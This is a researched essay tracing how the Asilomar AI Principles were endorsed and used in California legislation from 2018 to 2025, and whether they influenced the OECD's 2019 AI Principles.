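# Government uptake of the Asilomar AI Principles: California's 2018 resolution and what followed

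## The Asilomar Principles and California's 2018 resolution

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. Researchers and other invited experts drafted them, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published them after a conference it held in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. In the summer of 2018 both houses of the California Legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215), which expressed support for the Principles by name but did not create any law.

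### Who wrote the Principles, and how

Scientists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to set limits for biotechnology, as GeekWire noted in its January 2017 report on the AI meeting. The new conference, Beneficial AI 2017, was a sequel to one that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had organised in Puerto Rico two years earlier, according to *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), an account by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute that took part. FLI's short profile of the project, *Asilomar AI Principles*, describes the meeting as one of its "invite-only" conferences.

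FLI also drafted the original principles. According to its own account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and the organisers revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups proposed several new principles, reworded existing ones, and in several cases kept competing versions of the same principle. FLI then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

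The high bar of 90% support probably explains why so many of the Principles are so general, since specific commitments lose votes in a mixed group. FLI had also invited the participants and begun the text they worked from. Its account mentions no stage at which the wider public could comment.

Some signers accepted the list as a whole but had reservations about individual principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but added that "this principle bothers me". He thought it suggested that superhuman AI was close, and so drew attention away from nearer problems such as job losses. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought Principle 10, on aligning highly autonomous systems with human values, was too narrow, because the same concern applies where a human makes the final decision.

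The Principles fall into three groups. Numbers 1 to 5, on research issues, cover the goals, funding and culture of AI research. Numbers 6 to 18, on ethics and values, make up more than half the list and range from privacy to autonomous weapons. Numbers 19 to 23 deal with longer-term issues, meaning AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2017. Six of the 23 bear most directly on what governments went on to write about AI; the wording here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

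- Principle 6 (Safety): an AI system should remain "safe and secure" for as long as it operates, and it should be possible to verify this where feasible.
- Principle 11 (Human Values): the design and operation of AI should be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity".
- Principle 16 (Human Control): people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems".
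- Principle 21 (Risks): AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact.
- Principle 22 (Recursive Self-Improvement): systems that improve or copy themselves, in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number, require "strict safety and control measures".
- Principle 23 (Common Good): developers should build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity.

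Almost every principle uses the word "should". Only Principle 13, on personal data and liberty, and Principles 21 and 22 use "must". A few identify who ought to act, such as "teams developing AI systems" in Principle 5. None gives a task to a public body or attaches a penalty, so a government that adopted the list word for word would still have to decide how to implement it.

FLI opened the Principles for signature online, where anyone can add a name through a form. GeekWire counted more than 800 names within the first month, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The total on FLI's page has since reached 5,720. An older count on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so roughly two in three signers at that point came from outside the field.

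### ACR 215 in the Legislature

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, the Legislature's lower house, introduced ACR 215 on 5 April 2018. He was vice chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, which had held a joint hearing on AI with a committee on emerging technologies on 6 March. The agenda, *Identifying the promises and challenges of artificial intelligence* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2018), described the hearing as a discussion of the future of California public policy.

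In *Kiley*, a 2018 interview by Kayla Nick-Kearney for the trade outlet Techwire, the Assemblymember complains that the Legislature had considered AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way", although advances in the technology would shake nearly every area of policy. Principle 3 asks for a constructive exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers, and Kiley's stated aim was modest: he presented the resolution as "a way to begin that dialogue". He also pointed to the Principles' prominent supporters, citing the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple along with Musk and Hawking. Nick-Kearney named two organisations backing the Principles at that stage: FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

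The votes and dates below come from LegiScan's *CA ACR215*, an online history of the measure. The discussion times come from Digital Democracy's *ACR 215*, which indexes recordings of legislative hearings.

| Date in 2018 | Step | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Kiley introduces the resolution | – | – |
| 19 June | Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
| 25 June | Assembly floor | adopted, no tally given | 6 minutes |
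| 14 August | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| 30 August | Senate floor | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
| 7 September | Filing with the Secretary of State as Resolution Chapter 206 | – | – |

The missing Assembly tally for 25 June matters little, because other sources describe the result. Open States' *ACR 215*, a second tracking service's history, also lacks the tally. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96 (Hoover)* (2023) reported no "no" votes on the measure in either house, and Techwire's *Kiley*, a follow-up article from late 2018, called both votes unanimous.

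The outcome can hardly have been in doubt. LegiScan lists 73 sponsors from the 80-seat Assembly, including Kiley, though it gives five of them the Senate titles they took later. It labels 52 as Democrats, 20 as Republicans and one as an independent. The 73 include all ten members of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named in its *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019). Another Republican, John Moorlach, presented the resolution in the Senate.

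The bill histories show no votes against the resolution at any stage. Three senators' votes are missing without a recorded reason, two in committee and one on the floor. Members discussed the resolution for about an hour in all, half of it in the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the vote tallies don't show what they asked. Open States lists three versions of the text, from introduction, enrollment and final filing, and no amended version. The only revision in the history is to the list of coauthors, on the day the Assembly adopted the measure.

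Members gave up little by voting for a resolution that cost nothing and had more than 70 sponsors, so their unanimous support is weak evidence that they felt strongly about it. The privacy committee does not seem to have considered the resolution one of its main achievements. The contents list of its summary for the session includes a resolution on Global Accessibility Awareness Day but not ACR 215.

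### What the resolution contains

The final text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), is mostly a preamble of six recitals, the clauses that begin with "Whereas". Three describe the progress of AI, the industries it may disrupt and the good it could do if developers keep it secure, reliable and in line with human values. One recounts the Asilomar meeting. The next reproduces all 23 Principles in full, with almost no changes. The last notes that more than 1,200 leading AI researchers had endorsed them by March 2018.

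In the single operative sentence that follows, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. The remaining clause directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author "for appropriate distribution", and names no agency, company or university as a recipient. In Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*, the lobbyist Chris Micheli gives the same clause as the usual ending for an Assembly concurrent resolution.

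The Legislature endorsed all 23 principles together, so members never had to say which ones applied to California, which mattered most, or what should happen when two of them conflicted. The list includes Principle 18, against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which is largely outside a state legislature's control. It also includes Principles 21 to 23, so every California senator who voted in 2018 backed a text about existential risk and superintelligence. Many of them may not have given those principles much thought, since the resolution required no action on either subject.

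### What a concurrent resolution can do

A concurrent resolution is a statement that both houses of the California Legislature adopt without sending it to the governor. According to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, these resolutions usually concern the Legislature's internal business. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines them as taking effect once both houses have approved them and they are filed with the Secretary of State. The standard example is a resolution adopting the two houses' joint rules. Legislators also use concurrent resolutions to state an opinion or mark an occasion. Micheli gives the example of a 2019 resolution recognising Infrastructure Week.

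A concurrent resolution cannot make law, as the California Supreme Court held in 1896 (*114 Cal. 578*). The governor had appointed Captain John Mullan to recover money that California claimed from the federal government. In 1883 the Legislature adopted a concurrent resolution that ratified the appointment and directed the governor to pay Mullan 20% of any money recovered. Mullan later sued the state for payment and lost. The court held that under the state constitution laws pass only by bill, so a "mere resolution" binds only "the members of the house or houses adopting it", even if the Legislature meant to bind the state.

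The California Supreme Court did accept that a concurrent resolution is enough where the constitution requires only the Legislature's approval, as it did for new city charters. Nearly a century later, in *American Federation of Labor v. Eu* (1984), the same court again distinguished resolutions from statutes. It kept off the ballot a voter initiative that would have forced legislators to adopt a resolution calling for a federal balanced-budget amendment, partly because adopting a resolution that leaves California law unchanged is not enacting a statute.

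ACR 215 attempted far less than the resolution in Mullan's case. It gave no orders and authorised no spending, and the Legislature's lawyers marked it as needing no review by a fiscal committee. It therefore created no new duties for AI companies or state agencies and no new rule for courts to apply. Legislators remained free to vote for bills that contradicted any of the 23 Principles. FLI announced the result under the headline *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but acknowledged that the Principles set no enforceable policies. The headline also slightly overstates the endorsement, since the governor had no part in it.

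The filing number, "Resolution Chapter 206", can also mislead readers because it looks much like a chapter number, which the California Secretary of State defines as the number a bill receives after the governor signs it. The privacy committee's 2023 analysis shortens the filing number to "Chap 206, Stats. 2018", which a reader could easily mistake for a citation to a statute.

Soft law refers to standards that an official body adopts without making them legally binding. ACR 215 is a weak form of soft law because it sets no deadline and requires no reporting. The Legislature could have promised more and still used a concurrent resolution. In *SCR 17*, a 2023 measure on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the Legislature "commits to examining and implementing" the blueprint's principles in its own legislation. No court would enforce that promise, but a voter or a lobbyist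 could hold a legislator to it.

### Three grades of evidence for uptake

The resolution did not require anyone to do anything, so any effect it had must appear in what people later chose to write. Evidence of such an effect comes in three grades, each of which proves something different.

Named endorsement means that an official text supports the Principles by name, as ACR 215 does. It shows clear approval but does not prove that anyone changed a policy as a result.

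Documented use means the record shows that a text's drafters drew on the Principles. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzes a bill on liability for harm caused by AI, cites both the Principles and ACR 215 to explain why AI's risks call for accountability. This documents use in the committee's analysis, but showing that the Principles influenced the bill itself would require further evidence.

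Parallel wording means that a text merely resembles the Principles. In SCR 17, the Legislature endorsed "Safe and Effective Systems", which sounds like Principle 6, but it took the phrase from the White House blueprint. Resemblance is the weakest evidence of influence when the idea is common, and drafters could have found the ideas of safety, human dignity and human control in many places. A later official text that called for strict controls on recursively self-improving AI would be stronger evidence, because far fewer documents of the time contained anything similar.

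## What California did with the Principles after 2018

ACR 215 did not require anyone to act, so the Principles could have force in California only if other officials chose to use them. Several did over the next seven years. One bill would have written all 23 Principles into state law, but legislators removed them from the bill.

### The Little Hoover report

The Little Hoover Commission is an independent state agency that studies how California's government works and advises the governor and the Legislature. It spent much of 2018 on AI and published its findings that November, less than three months after ACR 215 was filed. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes a state government "underprepared to take the lead" and makes ten recommendations, including a special adviser to the governor, a chief AI officer in each agency and a state AI commission.

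A box near the front of the report describes ACR 215 and reprints six of the Principles. Four deal with matters already familiar to a state government: talks between researchers and policymakers, AI in the courts, personal data, and shared prosperity. The other two are Principle 20, on the importance of advanced AI, and Principle 23, on superintelligence. The commission left out Principles 21 and 22, which call for measures to address catastrophic risks and self-improving systems. It thought AI smarter than people was "likely several decades away or more".

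Only the fifth recommendation names the Principles. It asks the state to prepare workers for new kinds of jobs, partly through apprenticeships and other on-the-job training. The commission wrote that sharing the benefits of AI broadly, "as embodied in the Asilomar AI Principles", is "already state policy", and that these programmes should therefore be an early priority.

That claim is too strong for a resolution that bound nobody outside the Legislature. Still, there is a documented case of an official commission using the principle on shared prosperity to argue for an apprenticeship programme. The argument probably changed little, because jobs and training take up much of the report and the commission had many other reasons to recommend apprenticeships.

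Two other recommendations ask the state to use or promote AI "within an ethical framework". Neither proposes the Principles as that framework.

### AB 594: into a bill and out again

Rudy Salas, a Democratic member of the Assembly, made that connection the following spring. His bill, AB 594, began in February 2019 as a one-sentence placeholder declaring an intent to legislate on AI. On 19 March he replaced that text with a "California Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020", which would have created a chief AI officer in the state's Department of Technology and an eight-member advisory commission.

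The March version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019) listed all 23 principles in a proposed section of the Government Code. It placed them among the definitions, alongside "commission" and "artificial intelligence", so they had no legal effect of their own. Their effect depended on a later clause, which required the commission to recommend ways to "establish an ethical framework informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles".

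"Informed by" is a loose requirement. A commission could have considered every principle, rejected half of them and still reasonably said that it had complied. Its report, due by 1 January 2022, would have been advisory, and the bill specified that the state need not act on it without further legislation. At least three steps therefore separated the Principles from any rule binding on a company or agency: the commission's report, another bill and the governor's signature.

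Even so, AB 594 went much further than ACR 215. It would have created a statutory duty for a named public body to complete a task involving the Principles by a set date.

In *AB 594* (2019), an analysis for the hearing on 2 April, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reminded members of ACR 215 and concluded that a framework informed by the Principles was "consistent with prior public policies supported by this Legislature". A symbolic resolution can help a later bill by making it look like the continuation of an earlier proposal. AB 594 probably did not need that help. The committee approved it 11–0, but a week earlier it had approved another AI commission by the same vote, in a bill that did not rely on the Principles.

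Staff quoted eight of the 23 principles as examples, including ones on privacy, liberty and AI in the courts. None of the eight came from the longer-term group, although the bill would have added a sentence about superintelligence to the Government Code.

The successive versions of the bill show when the Principles disappeared:

| Version of AB 594 | Advisory commission | The Principles | Provision on ethics |
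|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | none | absent | none |
| 19 March | eight members | all 23, in the definitions | advice on an ethical framework "informed by" them |
| 16 May | deleted | deleted | none |
| 30 August, the version that passed | none | absent | state guidelines with a standard on "ethical use" |

By May the bill had reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what proposals would cost. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the committee passed it "as amended" on 16 May by 13–0, with five members not voting. The California Legislature's text of the same date drops the chapter that contained the commission and the Principles, and keeps only the section on the chief AI officer. That section still refers to a definition of AI in the deleted chapter, which suggests that legislators cut the chapter as a block and did not consider the Principles separately.

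The bill's texts and vote records give no reason for the cut. The most likely reason is duplication. In April the privacy committee's staff had counted several AI bills and urged their sponsors not to create "duplicative commissions". Another of those bills, AB 976 by the committee's chair, Ed Chau, proposed its own eight-member AI commission. LegiScan's *CA AB976* records that AB 976 also came out of committee on 16 May, by 18–0 and with no amendment. Cost is a weaker explanation, since members of both commissions would have been unpaid apart from expenses.

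On either explanation, the Principles dropped out because they were attached to the wrong commission. Nothing in the bill's history suggests anyone objected to them, but nobody seems to have fought for them either. AB 976 as introduced contained no similar instruction about ethics, although its sponsors included Salas and Kevin Kiley, who authored ACR 215.

The Senate rewrote AB 594 on 30 August, making the chief AI officer a position that the Department of Technology "may" create. The bill instead required the department to adopt guidelines for the state government's own use of AI by January 2021. The final text lists four subjects for those guidelines, beginning with "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good". The March version had used the phrase "ethical use" in the same clause as the Principles, but the August version used it without mentioning them.

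The ethics provision was now stronger in one respect, because the department would have had to adopt guidelines, whereas the commission could only have offered advice. Legislators apparently found that they could write a firmer duty with their own phrase, "ethical use", than with the 23 principles, but they left the department to decide what the phrase meant.

The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 79–0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 2 October. In his veto message, Newsom (2019) wrote that legislation was "not necessary" because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating technologies such as AI, and a new Future of Work Commission was studying AI's effect on jobs. The Legislature dropped the matter in January 2020.

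The Principles had been removed from the bill more than four months before Newsom vetoed it, so the veto does not count as a rejection of them.

### AB 459 and FLI's letter

In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459* (2019), Kiley calls the resolution, ACR 215, "only the first step" and says his own bill, AB 459, "builds on" it. Yet the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 459* (2019) does not mention the Principles. The bill would have required the commission proposed in AB 976 to recommend minimum standards for the state government's use of AI.

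Those standards closely match a proposal from FLI, which had written to the privacy committee in support of AB 976. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976* (2019) quotes two reasons from the letter: the commission would include experts from outside government, and the state would try AI in carefully monitored pilot projects before using it widely. FLI then suggested that the commission might also develop minimum standards to do four things:

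- foster accountability when state services use AI
- give priority to the safety and security of the state's AI systems
- protect the privacy of California residents
- monitor the effects of AI across the state, including lost jobs and discrimination.

AB 459 contains the same four items in the same order and almost the same words. After summarising FLI's suggestion, staff wrote that this "is precisely what this bill does."

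It is harder to tell who was following whom. Kiley amended AB 459 on 25 March, and staff had FLI's letter for the hearing on AB 976 the next day. Kiley may have copied the list from FLI, FLI may have been endorsing an amendment it knew was coming, or the two may have worked on it together. In any case, wording this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is better evidence of contact than a shared concern with safety or privacy would be.

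It shows the influence of FLI as an organisation, though, which is different from the influence of the Principles. Two years after publishing them, FLI was asking California for measures that a state government could carry out. The bill's standards on safety and privacy have counterparts in the Principles, but AB 459 also asked for an appeals process for decisions made by AI tools, and for checks on bias and discrimination. None of the 23 principles mentions appeals, bias or discrimination. The passages that staff quoted from FLI's letter do not cite the Principles either.

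FLI also wanted the commission's recommendations to have practical effect, and suggested that the Legislature might need to instruct the Department of Technology to adopt them formally. Staff thought that decision should wait until the commission had made its recommendations.

AB 459 could take effect only if AB 976 became law by 1 January 2020, and neither bill was enacted. The Assembly passed AB 976 by 78–0 in May, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 30 August, the same day that guidelines were added to AB 594. The Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *Mid-Session 2019 Legislative Summary* (2019) lists AB 459 as held in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, so it never reached a vote of the full Assembly. The summary also lists SB 348, a bill on strategic plans for AI in state agencies, as held in the same committee.

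None of these four bills, which followed the Little Hoover report, became law. The Principles endorsed in ACR 215 did not enter California law in 2019, but neither did several more practical proposals with broad support, and legislators' doubts about the Principles cannot explain those failures.

### A second resolution in 2023

Assemblymember Josh Hoover brought the Principles back to the Legislature in June 2023 with ACR 96, a resolution that would have expressed "continued support" for them as guiding values. AI had by then become a much larger public issue. Two weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signers of a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

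The text was almost the same as ACR 215. It updated the number of signers to nearly 1,800 AI researchers and nearly 4,000 others, but proposed nothing beyond what the Legislature had already approved. It did not mention anything California had done with the Principles since 2018.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff supported the idea and suggested that legislators could use the 23 principles when deciding on AI policy. They described the Principles loosely, as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, an idea that appears in none of the 23. They also wrote that the measure did "not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the recent statement on extinction, although Principle 21, which their analysis prints in full, calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Five years after California first endorsed the Principles,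 the committee's staff still read them mainly as a guide to ethical product design.

No organisation registered support or opposition. FLI had backed the 2018 resolution, but by this time it was campaigning for much stronger measures. In an open letter earlier in 2023, it had asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

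The Assembly passed ACR 96 by 74–0, but the resolution died in the Senate. One policy database wrongly lists it as enacted, so anyone relying on that entry would count two California endorsements of the Principles instead of one. The failure of ACR 96 did not cancel ACR 215, but only the Assembly renewed its support.

In the same year the Legislature did adopt SCR 17, in which it promised to examine and implement the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In ACR 96 it had offered the Principles only support. The blueprint was newer, came from a government and dealt with harms from automated systems that people were already using. Senators may have thought that another statement in favour of the 2017 list would add nothing. A low-priority resolution can also die because nobody schedules it.

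### Background material in 2025

By 2025 the Principles had become part of the standard introduction that legislative staff gave to bills on AI risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) and its June analysis of AB 316, written two months later, contain the same passage on the Principles, word for word. In both analyses the passage is part of a general discussion of the dangers of AI, before staff turn to what the bill would do.

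SB 813 would have given AI developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their product, while AB 316 removed a possible defence by preventing defendants from arguing that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously. The introduction fits both bills equally well and did not help senators choose between them, because the Principles are, in the committee's words, "aspirational rather than prescriptive".

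The passage also misquotes the Principles. It quotes "one key admonition" as being that people should "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential", but no principle contains those words. The closest is Principle 21, which presupposes such risks and calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to them, rather than just recognition.

The text of the Principles stayed the same, but committee staff highlighted different parts of it. In 2019 the privacy committee's staff chose privacy, liberty and transparency in the courts, and in 2025 the Judiciary Committee's staff chose only catastrophic risk. The Principles are broad enough that each staff found in them what concerned legislators at the time. This breadth has probably helped to keep the Principles in circulation, but it also means that a citation is poor evidence that they guided anyone's decision.

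SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers some of the same ground as Principle 21, but that overlap does not show that its drafters used the Principles. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by experts convened at Newsom's request, was a much closer source. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, amended the bill the following month to take up the report's recommendations.

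## Whether the Principles shaped the OECD AI Principles and other international texts

The most likely place to find the Asilomar Principles' influence outside California is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where mostly wealthy democracies coordinate policy. In May 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. OECD staff knew of the Asilomar list, because they described it in print. There is much less evidence that anyone used it to draft the OECD principles, which omit the ideas most particular to Asilomar.

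### How the OECD drafted its principles

The OECD held its first forum on AI in 2016, shortly before the Asilomar conference. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, AIGO, to identify principles that would help people trust and adopt AI. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AIGO had more than 50 members and met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD Council adopted it on 22 May.

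The OECD (2019) announced that 42 governments had signed up to its AI Principles. These were its 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD now counts 47 adherents.

Outside wording could have entered the text in the AIGO experts' proposals or later, when the OECD reviewed those proposals and developed them into the final principles. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) describes this process, and two staff members of the Harvard centre sat on AIGO. The experts' names are public, but much less is known about who suggested which words in the committee.

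The Recommendation is soft law, like ACR 215, but a stronger form. OECD recommendations carry "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them", and under this one the committee had to report on progress after five years. That report led to a revision of the Recommendation in 2024.

The OECD's list of participants includes 55 AIGO members. Thirty-three came with national delegations or from the European Commission. Nine came through bodies that represent business, civil society, trade unions and the internet's technical community at the OECD. The remaining 13 were invited experts, including Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI. No one is listed as representing FLI, either among the members or among the 17 other people the OECD thanked for their contributions.

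Several organisations with competing lists of principles did have people there. The engineers' association IEEE, which was writing a long set of guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, had one member and two other contributors. UNI Global Union, which had published ten principles, had a member. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group whose Public Voice project had issued *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. An official from the Japanese ministry that had drafted two sets of AI guidelines also contributed.

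The Principles could have influenced the group even though FLI was absent from it. Any member could have brought them to a meeting, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had signed them. But unlike its competitors, FLI had nobody in the group whose job was to defend its wording.

One of those competitors claimed credit on the day of adoption. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) credited civil society groups and the Public Voice project with "a key role" in developing the text. EPIC had an obvious interest in that account, but its executive director, Marc Rotenberg, was a member of AIGO, which gave it a known way to influence the text. Any similar claim for the Asilomar Principles would lack such a connection.

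### What OECD staff wrote about the Principles

The one clear trace of the Principles at the OECD is in its 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. Chapter 5, *AI policies and initiatives*, describes them in one sentence as values meant to keep AI safe and good for society in the near and long term. A table lists them among about two dozen sets of guidelines, including those from Google, Intel, the Japanese government and the University of Montreal. The chapter sorts the publishers into five communities and places FLI in the technical one, with IEEE and two computing societies.

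That classification is a little odd for a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology. It suggests that OECD staff regarded the Principles as advice from researchers to other researchers. The chapter likewise observes that many of the lists in the table focus on the people who build AI systems.

The chapter shows that OECD staff had read the Principles or at least knew what they covered, but it does not show that AIGO or the committee drafted from them. The published version mentions the adoption of the Recommendation, so the drafters cannot have used it, although they may have used the research behind it. The Recommendation's background note says that earlier OECD work, including descriptions of "AI initiatives from governments and other stakeholders", showed the need for a common policy. This is the best documentary link available between the Principles and the Recommendation, and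 it depends on a survey of many initiatives.

The same chapter lists the themes that the various guidelines share, including human values and rights, non-discrimination, privacy, safety and security, skills, transparency, and accountability. The list omits arms races, catastrophic risk and superintelligence. Whatever OECD staff took from Asilomar, they did not count its longer-term principles among the shared themes.

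*Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, a policy paper recording AIGO's deliberations, directly informed the draft Recommendation. In its summary of the paper, the OECD highlights an agreed understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. The Asilomar list defines no terms, so it could not have helped with either.

The Recommendation does not mention the Principles by name. Its opening recitals cite the OECD's earlier standards, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also acknowledge "important work" on AI in "other international governmental and non-governmental fora". That phrase could include the Asilomar conference, but it could equally refer to IEEE, the Public Voice project and many others. The documented use of the Principles is limited to a survey chapter.

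### Comparing the wording

What remains is parallel wording. Five themes from the Principles have a recognisable counterpart in the OECD text of 2019.

| Theme | Asilomar Principles | OECD text of 2019 | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over time (6) | "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" | "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" | AIGO's own work on the AI lifecycle |
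| Human values (11) | "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" | "freedom, dignity and autonomy", with "diversity" later in the list | the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Explanation (7 and 8) | after harm, "possible to ascertain why"; in court, "a satisfactory explanation" | people affected can "understand the outcome" and "challenge" it | the Public Voice guidelines |
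| Shared benefit (14 and 15) | prosperity "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity" | benefits "broadly and fairly shared" | the OECD's earlier work on inclusive growth |
| Human control (16) | people "choose how and whether to delegate decisions" | "capacity for human determination" | the Public Voice guidelines; IEEE |

The closest match is on safety, and it looks like borrowing on its own, but the OECD's drafters did not need Asilomar to suggest a reference to the lifecycle. They had spent months on the subject, and AIGO had a subgroup devoted to it. The Recommendation defines the AI system lifecycle in four phases, beginning with planning and design, whereas Asilomar's "operational lifetime" would more naturally begin when somebody puts the system to use. The two texts also set different tests. Principle 6 calls for safety that is verifiable where feasible, while the OECD calls for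 systems that pose no "unreasonable safety risk" under normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions.

Both lists describe human values in words that have been standard in human rights documents since 1948, and the OECD cites the Universal Declaration directly. The OECD list is also longer, adding non-discrimination, social justice and labour rights, none of which the Asilomar Principles mention.

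The Asilomar and OECD provisions on explanation are only loosely similar. Principle 7 applies only after an AI system has caused harm, and Principle 8 applies only in court. The OECD clause covers anyone affected by a system, and anyone harmed by its output should be able to challenge that output using information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it. The Public Voice guidelines are much closer to the OECD clause. They include a right to know the basis of an AI decision, with access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques that produced the outcome".

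The OECD Recommendation and Asilomar Principle 15 both use the words "broadly" and "shared" about economic benefit. The OECD uses them in calling on governments to work with other groups on jobs, safety at work and entrepreneurship, whereas Principle 15 does not specify who is responsible. The OECD already used the term "inclusive growth", and one of the standards cited in the Recommendation is a declaration on small firms with "Inclusive Growth" in its title. Asilomar could be the source of the wording, but an OECD official could also have written it without seeing the Principles.

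The OECD's wording is most distinctive on human control, where it suggests sources other than Asilomar. Its original phrase, "human determination", is unusual, but the Public Voice guidelines also contain a "Right to Human Determination", meaning that a person should make the final decision. IEEE's 2017 draft was firmer, recommending that AI systems "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". In 2024 the OECD replaced its phrase with "capacity for human agency and oversight". "Human agency and oversight" is the first of seven requirements in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in April 2019. Neither version of the OECD clause uses Principle 16's idea of choosing whether to delegate.

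Each of the five matches can be explained without the Asilomar Principles. The Public Voice guidelines are a closer match on explanation and human control, and EPIC, which published them, had a representative in AIGO. EPIC's claim to influence is therefore more credible than one made for Asilomar, although similar wording does not prove EPIC's influence either.

### The themes with no OECD counterpart

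A theme shared by two documents is better evidence of influence when few other documents contain it. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) gives a rough measure of how common each theme was by searching 27 sets of AI principles, beginning with Asilomar, for ten topics. The sets came from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. Nine of the topics were familiar, such as privacy, fairness, transparency and safety, and the tenth was artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of work) and superintelligence.

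They chose keywords for each topic by hand, then used a language tool trained on news articles to find words with similar meanings. They counted a topic as covered if any of these words appeared in a document, so one passing mention was enough. Even so, they found that most of the 27 documents did not cover general intelligence or superintelligence, and only one covered all ten topics.

The method Zeng and colleagues use cannot show who copied whom, and keywords can mislead. They point out that "race" in the Asilomar list refers to competition between researchers or nations, while in a trade union's list it refers to discrimination. FLI uses "self-improvement" to describe a danger from advanced AI systems, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence uses it to describe a duty of researchers. These examples are useful for tracing influence because they identify ideas that would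 stand out in a later text.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation has no counterpart to Asilomar Principle 18 on an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, Principle 22 on recursive self-improvement or Principle 23 on superintelligence. It comes closest to Asilomar's longer-term principles in a recital acknowledging that future uses of AI and their effects "may be hard to foresee". Principle 19 also urges caution about what AI might become, but the OECD concludes from this uncertainty that people need to be able to trust AI if they are to adopt it.

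These gaps have ordinary explanations. The OECD deals with economic and social policy, so weapons were never a likely subject. Dozens of governments had to accept the text, and it was meant to be something members could implement. A clause on machines that redesign themselves would have been hard to agree on in 2019 and harder to carry out.

Drafters may have read all 23 Principles and kept only the uncontroversial ones, which would have removed everything that could identify the source. The comparison cannot rule out that kind of influence, but it gives no reason to believe it occurred.

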